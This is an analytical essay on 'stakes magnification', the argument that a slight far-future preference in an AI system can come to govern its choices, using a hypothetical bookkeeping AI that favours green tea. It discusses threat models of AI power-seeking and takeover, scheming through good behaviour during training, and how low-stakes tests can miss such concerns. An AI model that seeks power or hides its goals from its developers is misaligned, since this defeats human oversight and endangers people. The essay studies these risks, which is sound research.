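# When a Small Concern for the Distant Future Governs a Powerful Agent

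## What it means for an agent to care a little about the distant future

Suppose that a company runs an AI system to keep its accounts. The system mainly wants to get today's entries right. It also has one very slight preference about the far future: other things being equal, it would rather that more of the people who ever live drink green tea. (Talk of what the system wants is shorthand for the pattern of its choices. Nothing here requires it to have feelings about tea.)

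In this report, stakes magnification is the claim that a preference this slight can govern the system's choices once those choices affect enough of the future. The preference never gets stronger, but the amount of tea-drinking at stake grows until a tiny concern multiplied by a vast quantity outweighs a day of good bookkeeping. The preference about tea is the system's long-run concern, meaning the part of its motivation that values far-future outcomes for their own sake.

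*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a system that values drinking green tea slightly too much as an example of trivial misalignment, where "misaligned" means having goals that people did not intend or would not want. Thorstad argues that such a small flaw gives no reason to fear a catastrophe. If stakes magnification is right, whether a small flaw is reason for fear depends on how much the system can affect.

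An AI could come to care about the distant future without anyone intending it. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, notes that developers who train a system to be harmless might get one that also tries to minimise harm in the distant future. On his account, an AI has reason to seek power as a means only if it cares at least a little about some outcome, over a period long enough to gain the power and then use it. In a companion essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, he gives the example of a system that must fetch coffee within five minutes, which would not be helped by taking over the world if that took longer. He also concedes a weakness in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of the reachable universe. Training systems to do year-long tasks does not directly support that assumption. The bookkeeping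 system is therefore hypothetical, and whether real systems resemble it is a separate question.

### Utility, resources and risk

Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If correct accounts have a utility of 1 and accounts with an error have 0.9, the system prefers the correct ones. When an agent is unsure what its options will lead to, under the standard theory it compares their expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of utility 50, with utility 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain utility of 4.

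*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to avoid gambles, points out that differences in utility describe only how an agent chooses between gambles. Suppose the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001. Then the agent would take an even chance of $11 or $1,000 over an even chance of $10 or $1,001. This doesn't show how hard the agent would work for either dollar.

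In this framework, "caring a little" has to mean something like an exchange rate rather than a faint feeling. The bookkeeping system cares little about tea because it would accept one ruined day of accounts only in return for an enormous number of extra tea drinkers. Suppose that number is a trillion (10¹²). Each future tea drinker then has a trillionth of the utility of a day's accounts, and no ordinary business decision will ever reveal the preference.

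An outcome has terminal value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it as a means to something else. If a dollar reliably produces two extra tea drinkers, the dollar has an instrumental value of two trillionths for the bookkeeping system and a terminal value of zero.

Resources such as money, energy and computing power are useful to agents with very different terminal goals, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) mentions building the grandest possible temples, doing research and making paperclips as goals that would give an agent reason to settle the stars, because more resources would serve them. An agent with ten times the steel can make ten times the paperclips. The tea preference works the same way, since more energy and land can support more people and more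 tea. But once every entry in today's accounts is right, the system's concern for the accounts gives it no further use for a second planet.

Agents also differ in how they treat gambles over resources. An agent that is risk-neutral in resources values a gamble at its average payout. Offered $40 for sure or an even chance of $100 or nothing, it gambles, because the average payout is $50. An agent that is risk-averse in resources values each further dollar less than the one before, so it may well take the $40. For example, an agent that starts with nothing and whose utility is the square root of its wealth takes the $40, because the square root of 40 is about 6.3, while the gamble's expected utility is half the square root of 100, or 5.

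The difference becomes large when everything is at stake. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that is risk-neutral in resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate.

An agent's attitude to risk in resources also depends on what it can produce with them. If each unit of resources makes one paperclip, an agent that is risk-neutral in paperclips is also risk-neutral in resources. If each additional unit makes fewer paperclips than the last, the same agent will be risk-averse in resources.

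Finally, a utility function is bounded if it can never exceed some finite value, however good the outcome. Risk aversion alone does not guarantee a bound. The square root flattens as wealth rises but never stops climbing, so that 10²⁴ dollars would have a utility of 10¹². Compare a function that divides wealth by wealth plus 100. It gives 0.5 at $100 and 0.99 at about $10,000, and it never reaches 1. Agents with either function would take the $40, so that one small gamble cannot reveal which kind of agent one is dealing with, though only the unbounded agent sees much difference between a fortune and a galaxy. (*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems towards a bounded function, known as constant absolute risk aversion or CARA.)

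### Astronomical resources

How much could an agent conceivably affect? Most of the published estimates come from moral philosophy, and they count lives.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars, that each star could power a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. That would be enough computing power to simulate 10³⁸ minds at once. If each simulated life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives.

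Readers who doubt that a computer could host a person can use Bostrom's other figure. With 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean losing more than 10¹³ potential lives. He also reports a far larger estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which assumes that a civilisation could productively use all the energy now going to waste. He calls that assumption undesirable for a lower bound, since no known technology comes close to it.

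Bostrom's figures are rates of loss, but an agent deciding whether to pursue resources needs a total. People often confuse the two. The EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who borrow Bostrom's phrase usually mean the loss if expansion fails altogether, and it suggests calling that "astronomical stakes". Bostrom thought failure mattered far more than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so by his reckoning it would be worth waiting more than ten million years to cut the risk of failure by one percentage point.

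Greaves and MacAskill give the total number of future lives in six scenarios borrowed from Newberry. For each scenario, Newberry made a best guess at how long civilisation would last and a conservative estimate of how many lives it could support per century. Multiplying the two gives the total.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
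| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Greaves and MacAskill then estimate the expected number of future lives, an average of all the scenarios weighted by probability. The largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously accounts for almost all of this average. Giving the biological Milky Way scenario a probability of 0.01% adds 10³² lives. Greaves and MacAskill use "at least 10²⁴" as their main estimate. Because they share the worry that the argument depends entirely on tiny probabilities of speculative futures, they also run it with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the Earth-only figure.

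No particular exponent is reliable. Bostrom's larger figures assume engineering that nobody has attempted, and Greaves and MacAskill's depend on how likely one thinks space settlement and digital minds are. Lives are also only a stand-in for resources. An agent that wanted paperclips would care about the physical resources themselves, such as the sunlight available in the Solar System, which Greaves and MacAskill put at more than two billion times what people can draw on now.

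The argument does not need precise estimates. The bookkeeping system trades a day's accounts for a trillion tea drinkers, and even a future confined to Earth would hold a hundred trillion people. The system's calculation also depends on its own belief about how much it can affect. If it had never considered space settlement, that possibility would not raise the stakes in its calculation.

### What an agent would do and what it ought to do

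Greaves and MacAskill use these estimates to support strong longtermism, the moral view that what matters most about our present actions is how they affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend one version about how good our options are and another about what we ought to do. If 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

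Stakes magnification runs on the same arithmetic, a very small number times a very large one, but it is a claim about motivation. It predicts what an agent with certain preferences would do, and leaves open whether anyone should admire the result. (The small number is different too: in the extinction example it is a probability, and in the bookkeeping system it is the strength of a preference.)

Either claim could be true without the other. Greaves and MacAskill think that people almost entirely neglect the very long run and that this is a serious mistake, so evidence that people still neglect it would not refute them. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is good to bring extra happy people into existence. That dispute directly affects how much an empty galaxy matters morally, but not what the bookkeeping system pursues, because its goals call for tea drinkers whether or not their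 existence is good.

Bostrom's paper contains a moral counterpart of stakes magnification. He allowed that some kinds of value might not grow in proportion to population, for example because diversity is part of what is good. He argued that his conclusion would still roughly hold as long as some significant component of the good kept growing with population. His claim is about value, and it requires a "significant" component, whereas stakes magnification requires only a "slight" one.

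*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) sets out an argument about motivation that is a closer match, though it concerns people. In this argument, people get utility from two sources, which add together. Utility from spending on themselves levels off, while utility from spending on moral causes rises in proportion to the money, or nearly so. With extremely large resources, even someone with a weak preference for doing good would then devote almost everything to it.

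Suppose a woman gets utility of 1,000 times the natural logarithm of what she spends on herself, and 0.001 for every dollar she gives away. Until she has spent a million dollars on herself, she gets more utility from spending the next dollar on herself than from giving it away. With less than a million she gives nothing, and she looks entirely selfish. With a trillion and the same preferences, she keeps a million and gives away the other 99.9999%.

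*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this as a reason to expect a good future, because the preference that keeps growing might be for endless temples to a favoured god, or for living as long as possible. That objection doesn't affect the motivational claim, since a preference for temples would come to dominate spending just as surely as a preference for justice. The argument's weakness here is that it assumes a shape for people's preferences and offers no measurements of their behaviour.

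The rich woman's choice is also easier because she already owns the trillion, and giving it away breaks no promises. The bookkeeping system owns nothing, so to affect the far future on a large scale, it might have to neglect the accounts or take other people's resources. Thorstad makes this point against arguments from instrumental convergence in general. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and argues that people often treat the first as if it established the second. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

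Thorstad says the danger would require "rapid swamping," in which an agent values some goal so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs, for that agent, the badness of disempowering humanity. He thinks nobody has given good reason to expect such systems. One possible reason is stakes magnification, in which raising the feasible amount would turn a slight preference into a swamping one. Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously but agrees that one incentive to seek power does little to show whether an AI would seek it. That depends on everything the AI cares about, how satisfied it would be if it behaved well, how likely it is to succeed in gaining power, and what it is unwilling to do to get it.

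The bank robbery example shows where the two sides disagree. Thorstad says that he will sometimes bend his scruples but will not abandon them, even for great gain. An expected-utility maximiser that assigns a fixed disutility to violating its scruples, and always has a use for more money, would rob the bank for a large enough sum. It is not obvious that Thorstad's scruples work like that, or that an AI's would.

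## How growing stakes can make a small concern decisive

An agent that would rob a bank for a large enough sum gives only finite weight to its scruples, while the sum has no upper limit. The bookkeeping system likewise gives only finite weight to a day's accounts.

Stakes magnification generalises from cases like these. The argument appears to have no canonical statement, although writers on AI risk and on moral philosophy have published large parts of it. What follows is a reconstruction, with five premises:

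1. The long-run concern does not fade with time. A tea drinker a million years from now counts for as much as one next century.
2. The agent ranks its options by expected value.
3. Long-run value keeps growing with resources. A second galaxy adds as much as the first, or nearly.
4. The agent adds near-term and long-run value together, and the weights stay fixed as the amounts grow.
5. Capability gives the agent a real chance of affecting vast resources, at some near-term cost.

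The conclusion is that once the agent is capable enough, the long run decides.

The argument fails if any of its five assumptions is false. For instance, an agent that steeply discounts the future will give distant galaxies almost no weight, and an agent that treats theft as forbidden will not weigh it against the possible gains.

The standard illustration of the third premise is an AI that values paperclips. But *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) suggests that if people better understood how training generalises, they might be able to train agents that make some paperclips and then stop. So the premise depends on how training turns out, and it need not hold for every goal.

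Greater capability also doesn't guarantee that the agent has anything to gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if an agent keeps all its old options at the same value, and gives up nothing to get or use new ones, the new options cannot lower the best expected value it can attain. But the gain may be zero, and in practice an agent has to give something up to acquire and use resources. The result also concerns the agent's total value, so it doesn't settle whether any improvement would come in accounts or in tea.

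### The threshold

Call near-term value N and long-run value L. An agent with weight w on the long run then gives an outcome the value

(1 − w)N + wL.

At w = 0 it cares only about the near term, and at w = 1 only about the long run. Suppose it can give up one unit of near-term value for a probability p of gaining S, the stakes. The sacrifice costs it 1 − w. The chance is worth w × p × S. It therefore makes the trade when

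S > (1 − w) / (wp).

With a weight of one in a million and a probability of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.999999 divided by 0.0000001, or about ten million. An agent with the same preferences throughout therefore keeps its unit of near-term value when the stakes are nine million and gives it up when they are eleven million.

If the trade costs more than one unit, the threshold rises in proportion.

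| Weight (w) | Probability (p) | Near-term cost | Threshold for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 990 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1 | about 10⁷ |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1 | about 10⁹ |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1 | 1 | about 10¹³ |

Cutting a small weight to a thousandth of its size makes the threshold a thousand times higher. That would be a comfortable margin if the stakes varied by a factor of ten or so, but the estimates of future lives in the previous section run from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵. If L counts lives, and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of securing the 10³⁶ lives of the biological Milky Way scenario, a weight of slightly more than 10⁻³⁵ is enough. (In a finite universe there is always some weight too small to matter.)

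If the chance were one in ten, the bookkeeping system would give up a day's accounts for ten trillion tea drinkers, which is a tenth of the people in the Earth-only scenario.

The argument works when p is 0.1, or even 1, so it doesn't need tiny probabilities, which raise the separate problem of fanaticism.

One favourable trade is also not enough for the long run to dominate. For that, the agent must rank all its options as it would if only long-run value counted. Suppose no choice can gain or lose the agent more than one unit of near-term value. If long-run value has a weight of one in a million, it settles every choice between options whose expected long-run values differ by a million or more. Near-term value decides between options that are exactly tied in the long run.

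At low stakes, few choices affect the distant future enough for a small concern about it to be decisive, but at stakes of 10³⁶, a change of one part in 10³⁰ in the probability of success is enough. An agent that had no idea whether the colour of a column heading could change the fate of the galaxy by that much might treat the colours as tied and pick the more legible one.

Tarsney examines a moral version of this difficulty in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The effects of present actions on the far future may be so hard to predict that near-term considerations mostly determine expected value, however important the future is. In the threshold, p may fall as S rises. If a prize ten times larger is ten times less likely, the agent has no more reason to pursue it. The "real chance" in the fifth premise therefore matters as much as the vast resources.

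### What tests at low stakes can reveal

Suppose the developers of the bookkeeping system want to know whether it has a long-run concern. They offer it a choice between one unit of near-term value and a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 units of long-run value. If it weights long-run value at one in a million, the gamble is worth a ten-thousandth of a unit to it, so it takes the near-term unit and does the accounts. A system with no long-run concern would make the same choice.

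The refusal shows only that the weight is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in a million at the same odds and near-term loss, the developers would have to offer stakes of ten million, and the system would have to believe them.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes a similar contrast between weak and powerful systems. An AI with little power will probably improve a factory's output or filter messages in the way people intend. But a powerful AI with the goal of making paperclips could pursue it by taking control of the Earth's resources and launching missions to other planets. The behaviour differs because the AI can do more, even though its goal is the same.

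Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that slight deviations in a weak AI can become large ones when it is smarter. He compared this to the taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to eat healthily and later led them to Oreos. That taste was never slight, and its effects changed because the food on offer changed. His example therefore differs from stakes magnification, in which a slight preference, such as the one for tea, stays the same and only the amount at stake changes.

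Developers can improve the test by reducing the near-term loss. If the same gamble loses only a ten-thousandth of a unit, a system with a weight just above one in a million will take it. If there is no near-term loss, any positive weight will determine the choice. For example, if the system can lay out the ledger in two equally accurate ways, it should always pick the one that promotes tea. This kind of choice can reveal that a long-run concern exists, but not how strong it is.

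In practice, the developers would first have to think of testing for tea, and then distinguish a very faint preference from the ordinary variation in a system's answers.

If the system expects better opportunities later, its good behaviour now is harder to interpret. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether advanced AIs might perform well in training as a way to gain power afterwards, which he calls scheming. He compares such a system to a worker who enjoys making widgets, likes good performance reviews and wants money to give to charity. All three motives favour making good widgets, so the worker can pursue the charitable one without sacrificing the others. Likewise, a system could keep perfect accounts because it cares only about accounts, or because it wants people to trust it with more.

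### What counts as a small weight

A critic could reply that "one in a million" merely reflects the choice of units. Suppose L counts individual tea drinkers and w is one in a million. If L instead counts tea drinkers in millions, the weight on each unit must be a million times larger, relative to the weight on near-term value, to leave the agent's preferences unchanged. After rescaling so that the weights again add up to one, w is almost exactly one half. The agent now appears to care equally about the near term and the long run, although it makes all the same choices. The threshold at p = 0.1 becomes about ten of the new units, which is still ten million tea drinkers.

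The critic is right that the number means nothing on its own, but the exchange rate still holds when the units change. "One day's accounts for a trillion tea drinkers" describes the same preference whether we count the drinkers in ones or in millions. The rate is (1 − w)/w units of L for each unit of N, and dividing it by p gives the threshold.

Restating the weight this way answers only part of the objection. People who say they care a little about the distant future may mean that they care a little about each future person, or that the entire future matters to them only a little, perhaps as much as a day's work. In the second case, suppose we measure L so that the best attainable future scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The stakes can then never exceed 1, and an agent with a weight of one in a million will not give up one unit of near-term value for the long run, even if the long-run gain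 is certain.

Stakes magnification applies to an agent whose concern for each tea drinker is small but keeps adding up, not to one whose total concern for the future is small. Someone who warns that an AI may end up caring "slightly" about the long run has to say which kind of concern they expect training to produce. The answer depends partly on whether the concern has a cap.

### When near-term stakes rise as well

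The threshold calculation held the near-term harm fixed while the long-run stakes grew, but real increases in capability would probably raise both. If the bookkeeping system ran a national payroll, a mistake this week could leave millions of people without wages.

If c is the near-term cost of a trade, the long run wins when

pS / c > (1 − w) / w.

So a larger S doesn't necessarily change what the system chooses. If a promotion multiplies both S and c by a thousand, the system chooses as it did before.

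An agent that gives each future life a millionth of the weight of a present life will favor future lives only if they outnumber the present lives at stake by more than a million to one. If it must choose between protecting the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now and securing a guaranteed 10¹⁴ future lives, the Earth-only figure, the ratio is 10,000 to one and it protects the people alive now. With the Milky Way figure of 10³⁶ lives, the ratio is 10²⁶ to one, and the agent favors the future lives even if the chance of securing them is one in a billion. When the near-term stakes are this large, the argument depends on space settlement or something comparably big.

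There are reasons to expect the ratio to grow eventually. Some near-term goals, such as correct accounts, reach a point where they can't be improved further. Physics also limits what anyone can do soon. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so other stars are useless for a concern that covers only the coming year.

A more capable agent may also have to give up less to pursue a small concern. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about spending the next week with their family and about making a single paperclip. Taking over the world to check on the paperclip would require a month away, so they stay at home. A sufficiently powerful agent might be able to take over and still spend the week with their family, so their wish to be with their family would no longer be a reason against the takeover.

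The value of c could also be very large. If an agent has to harm people it cares about to get the resources, c includes everything they would lose. The agent's concern for them might still not protect them. Suppose the Milky Way's 10³⁶ lives were spread evenly over about a hundred billion stars. The Sun's share would be 10²⁵ lives, and at a weight of one in a million it would count for a billion times as much as everyone alive today. Sparing the Solar System would mean giving up only a tiny fraction of the galaxy, but an agent that adds up values would consider the absolute amount it gave up, which is enormous.

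### The closest published arguments

Greaves and Ord give the nearest formal parallel from moral philosophy in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. They consider someone who is unsure which theory correctly ranks populations of different sizes, and who weights each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. As the number of lives at stake grows, this method favours the options preferred by the Total View, which values a population by the sum of its members' welfare, and by Critical Level views, which count only welfare above a set level. This happens even if the person thinks those theories are probably false.

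A low credence in a theory plays the same role here as a low weight on the long run. The units problem also arises, since the method needs a common scale for the theories' values, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. But Greaves and Ord's result is about what someone unsure of the moral truth should do, and the bookkeeping system has a preference for tea rather than any uncertainty.

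Yudkowsky and Soares make the closest statement about AI in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book. They point out that people want only so much oxygen but can go on wanting to improve the world, so the two preferences combined are insatiable. Similarly, if just one of an AI's many goals can always be furthered with more resources, the AI will prefer to spend all the universe's remaining resources on that goal.

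Yudkowsky and Soares need no threshold, because in their scenario the AI's other goals are already satisfied. Pursuing the insatiable goal then sets back none of the others in the near term, so any positive weight on it is enough. Stakes magnification is the stronger claim that the insatiable goal can determine what the agent does even when pursuing it sets back the other goals. It therefore requires stronger premises, in particular that the agent adds its goals together at a fixed exchange rate.

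In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions a version of the argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In that version, an AI is likely to have at least one open-ended motive because its strange motives will be numerous and varied. Carlsmith sees little reason to assume they will be. He also argues that an open-ended motive would give the AI only some reason to take over, which other motives may outweigh. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, in which case even a little ambition would be enough to motivate it. He doubts that we should make that assumption, especially for AIs of intermediate ability.

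### Carlsmith on ambition and incentives

Carlsmith uses "ambition" to mean how much an AI wants the power that a successful takeover would bring. He discusses where ambition might come from in most detail in *Scheming AIs*, and that discussion bears on several of the premises.

Carlsmith first considers how far into the future an AI's goals extend. An AI that wants gold coins over the next six months has no reason to plan an escape that will take at least a year. Here too, he doubts that AIs will by default care about the whole future, or have what he calls "temporally impartial" goals, which give no weight to when something happens.

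Scheming doesn't require temporally impartial goals, since the opportunity only has to come soon enough for the AI to care. Stakes magnification requires concern for a more distant future. An AI that cares only about the next five years might have reason to scheme, but the prospect of eventually controlling galaxies wouldn't strengthen that reason.

Carlsmith then notes that if many AIs with different values joined an uprising, any one of them might end up with a small share of the resources, or none. This may not matter much to an AI that always values having more. In his example, an AI wants as many paperclips as possible over all time. It can make perhaps a dozen during training before its developers catch and modify it, or it can behave well and hope for an unlikely takeover that would yield 10⁷⁰. It chooses to wait for the takeover, which on these figures is the better option if the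 chance of success is above about one in 10⁶⁹.

That AI has a single goal, so the example doesn't yet involve a small concern outweighing a large one. In a footnote, Carlsmith gives the AI a second motive, satisfying its curiosity during training. He writes that even with so many paperclips at stake, the AI doesn't have to give the paperclip drive overwhelming priority, and that the outcome depends on how its values are structured.

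Carlsmith and a defender of stakes magnification would disagree here. If the AI adds curiosity and paperclips at a fixed exchange rate, and each paperclip counts equally, then paperclips outweigh curiosity unless the weight on them is almost unimaginably small. Anyone who denies that paperclips win has to deny that the AI's values work this way. Carlsmith's remark leaves open whether they do, and the large number of paperclips doesn't settle it.

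Like Thorstad, he objects to moving quickly from "power would help" to "the AI will seek power." Many people could use a billion dollars, and most would cross the street to collect a cheque for that amount, but few try to start billion-dollar companies. An AI that wants only to make at least one paperclip could use a galaxy to check and recheck that the paperclip exists, but this would add almost nothing. The AI would not give up a good chance of making a paperclip today for such a small gain.

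These cases fit the threshold, because starting a company is costly and usually fails, and most people's use for money levels off long before a billion dollars. They are evidence against the claim that everyone with a use for power will pursue it, but weaker evidence about an agent whose use for resources never levels off, since few people are like that.

Carlsmith later gave a fuller account of when an AI would "go rogue" by seeking power in ways people did not intend. The AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead, but it must also be able to plan and act on its plans, and its incentives overall must favour going rogue.

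He illustrates the incentives with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to leave her normal life and take on a new identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion) and how happy she is in her job (satisfaction).

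Carlsmith gives no formula and does not assume that the factors combine simply. If they did, she would steal when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > B,

where A is ambition, I inhibition, F failure aversion and B satisfaction. Raise the sum she could steal and A goes up, while the other terms stay roughly where they are. If A can rise without limit, some sum is large enough for any positive p. If A levels off, or if her refusal to steal has no price, there may be no such sum. Stakes magnification is thus a special case of Carlsmith's framework, and his reason for listing the other factors is that people too often leave them out.

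### Dominance without takeover

If concern for the long run dominates, an agent ranks all its options by their long-run value, but a takeover would not necessarily rank first. The agent's choice depends on which options it has and how well each would serve the long run.

Suppose the bookkeeping system has reached that point. It could earn money lawfully and spend it on promoting tea, with a 90% chance of creating a billion extra tea drinkers. Or it could try to seize power, with a 10% chance of creating a trillion and no gain if it fails. The expected yield is 900 million for the lawful plan and 100 billion for the takeover, so the system attempts the takeover. If better security cuts the takeover's chance of success to one in 100,000, its expected yield falls to 10 million and the system chooses the lawful plan, with the accounts playing no part in either decision.

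A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that lawful plans will often beat takeover. An AI could press for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a vast number of paperclips. The commenter says war is wasteful and might fail, and other AIs would have reason to fight back. Even if takeover became easier, its benefits might shrink relative to those of compromise. Another commenter replies that peaceful, lawful routes can also end in disaster, for instance if AIs persuade people to submit to them, or find a legal way to build factories whose heat boils the oceans.

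Takeover is also possible without dominance. An AI with modest goals might take over if it could do so quickly, safely and with almost no effort. Carlsmith thinks an AI with exactly the right long-term values would have much the same incentive to take over as one with slightly wrong values, because power would help it do good.

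## Discounting and time limits

The calculations so far have given a tea drinker a million years from now the same weight as one next century. This equal weighting is the argument's first premise, and it seems the easiest to deny. Economists routinely discount the future, and a company might well want a bookkeeping system that cares about this quarter and not at all about the distant future.

An agent discounts exponentially if each year of delay reduces an outcome's value by the same proportion. With a discount rate of δ, it multiplies the value of an outcome t years away by e^(−δt). At 1% a year, an outcome a century away keeps about 37% of its value. After a thousand years it keeps one part in 22,000, and after ten thousand years about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A hard time horizon is a cruder limit, under which the agent gives full value to everything before some date and none to anything after it.

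Discounting and time limits both greatly reduce astronomical stakes. The Earth-only future in the first section has 10¹⁴ lives spread over a million years, or a hundred million a year. At a discount rate of 1%, they count for as much as 10¹⁰ lives today, and a hundred-year time limit also leaves 10¹⁰ lives. The bookkeeping system would give up a day's accounts only for a trillion tea drinkers, so in either case it would keep the accounts even if it could secure that whole future for certain.

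Future lives across the Milky Way count for far less, because the galaxy takes so long to reach. Suppose its 10²⁵ lives per century began in ten thousand years, which is much sooner than even light could cross the galaxy. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all of them together would count for less than a billionth of a billionth of one life today.

### Resources that grow with the cube of time

A simplified example shows how much depends on the rate. Suppose an agent's probes leave Earth in every direction at a constant speed, through evenly scattered stars. The volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, so after t years the agent has resources of kt³, where k depends on the probes' speed and the density of stars. Each unit of resources yields one unit of value a year. (The example ignores the time needed to build the probes, the gaps between galaxies and the expansion of the universe,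 which will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach.)

The discounted total over all future time is

∫ kt³e^(−δt) dt = 6k/δ⁴.

This is finite for any positive rate, however long the expansion goes on. A hard horizon of T years gives kT⁴/4.

| How the concern fades | Total value |
|---|---|
| Hard horizon of 100 years | 2.5 × 10⁷k |
| Hard horizon of 1,000 years | 2.5 × 10¹¹k |
| Discount rate of 1% a year | 6 × 10⁸k |
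| Discount rate of 0.1% a year | 6 × 10¹²k |
| No fading, over ten billion years | 2.5 × 10³⁹k |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, about 99% of the total comes from the first thousand years, so the agent has almost no reason to care what its probes find after that.

If the agent has a second concern for the same resources, with no discounting and a weight of 10⁻²⁰, that concern contributes 2.5 × 10¹⁹k, about forty billion times as much as the discounted one. The second concern's weight would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10⁻³¹ for the two to be equal.

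So anyone who relies on discounting has to show that every part of the agent's motivation discounts the future, not just most of it. A concern with no time limit could develop alongside time-limited ones, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI that learns to minimise harm in the distant future as well as the present. On the other hand, nobody has shown that training produces weights as small as 10⁻²⁰. The weight could also be exactly zero, and may well be for an agent that has never considered the year 10,000.

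### Weitzman's lowest rate

The same arithmetic arises in the economics of climate policy. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considered how to value costs and benefits centuries away when nobody knows which interest rate will apply.

Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Weitzman argued for averaging the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth now at each rate) rather than the rates themselves. A dollar in 400 years is worth about 1.8 cents now at 1% and almost nothing at 5%, so the average is about 0.9 cents. That is about 1,500 times its value at the average rate of 3%, which is about six millionths of a dollar. Nearly all of the 0.9 cents comes from the 1% case, so events still further away should be discounted at very nearly 1%. Weitzman proved that, for any list of possible rates, the effective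 rate approaches the lowest one as the time horizon grows, and he allowed the lowest to be zero.

For the agent, weights take the place of probabilities. An agent with the concern discounted at 1% a year and the undiscounted concern weighted at 10⁻²⁰ has an effective discount rate close to 1% for the first four thousand years. The two concerns contribute equally at about year 4,600. By year 6,000 the effective rate is below one part in a hundred million a year.

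The comparison with Weitzman's planner is only an analogy, because the planner faces a single discount rate and doesn't know what it is, whereas the agent has two concerns at once. The same algebra applies if the agent adds its concerns together, which the argument assumes separately.

Gollier pointed out that one could instead average the amounts a dollar invested today would grow to by some future date. The effective rate then climbs towards the highest rate on the list as the date gets later. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) showed in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* that the two methods agree once the planner adjusts each case for how much an extra dollar would matter in it, and that the shared rate falls towards the lowest. The result requires the differences between the rates to be at least partly permanent. Similarly, a concern that did not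 fade over the first thousand years but then faded at 1% a year would not restore the astronomical stakes.

Weitzman later found that expected climate damage can grow without limit as the time horizon lengthens, even if the lowest possible discount rate has zero probability. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2011) treats the rate for discounting well-being, as opposed to money, as unknown. A rate of exactly zero has zero probability, and the probability density rises in proportion to the rate just above zero. The chance of extreme warming in the model is small, but it falls only slowly as the warming gets worse. The result depends on both of these assumptions and on subtracting climate damage from welfare separately instead of scaling down consumption. Weitzman admitted that he had "reverse engineered" the model to get this result.

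The result is much the same in the cubic example. If the agent spreads its concern over all discount rates from 0 to 2%, with none at zero and steadily more at higher rates, the total over ten billion years is about 2.5 × 10²³k, hundreds of trillions of times the total at a flat 1%.

A cut-off would remove the infinity in the climate model, for example by ignoring everything after 200 years or forbidding discount rates below 0.1%. Weitzman objected that this leaves a very large number whose size depends on an arbitrary cut-off. That is a serious problem for someone trying to find the right climate policy. But developers are choosing what to build, so an arbitrary minimum rate might suit them well if they could make it apply to every concern the system has.

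### When the clock starts

An agent that discounts everything at one exponential rate makes the same choices whether it counts the years from a fixed date or restarts the count each day, but an agent with several rates makes different choices depending on which method it uses.

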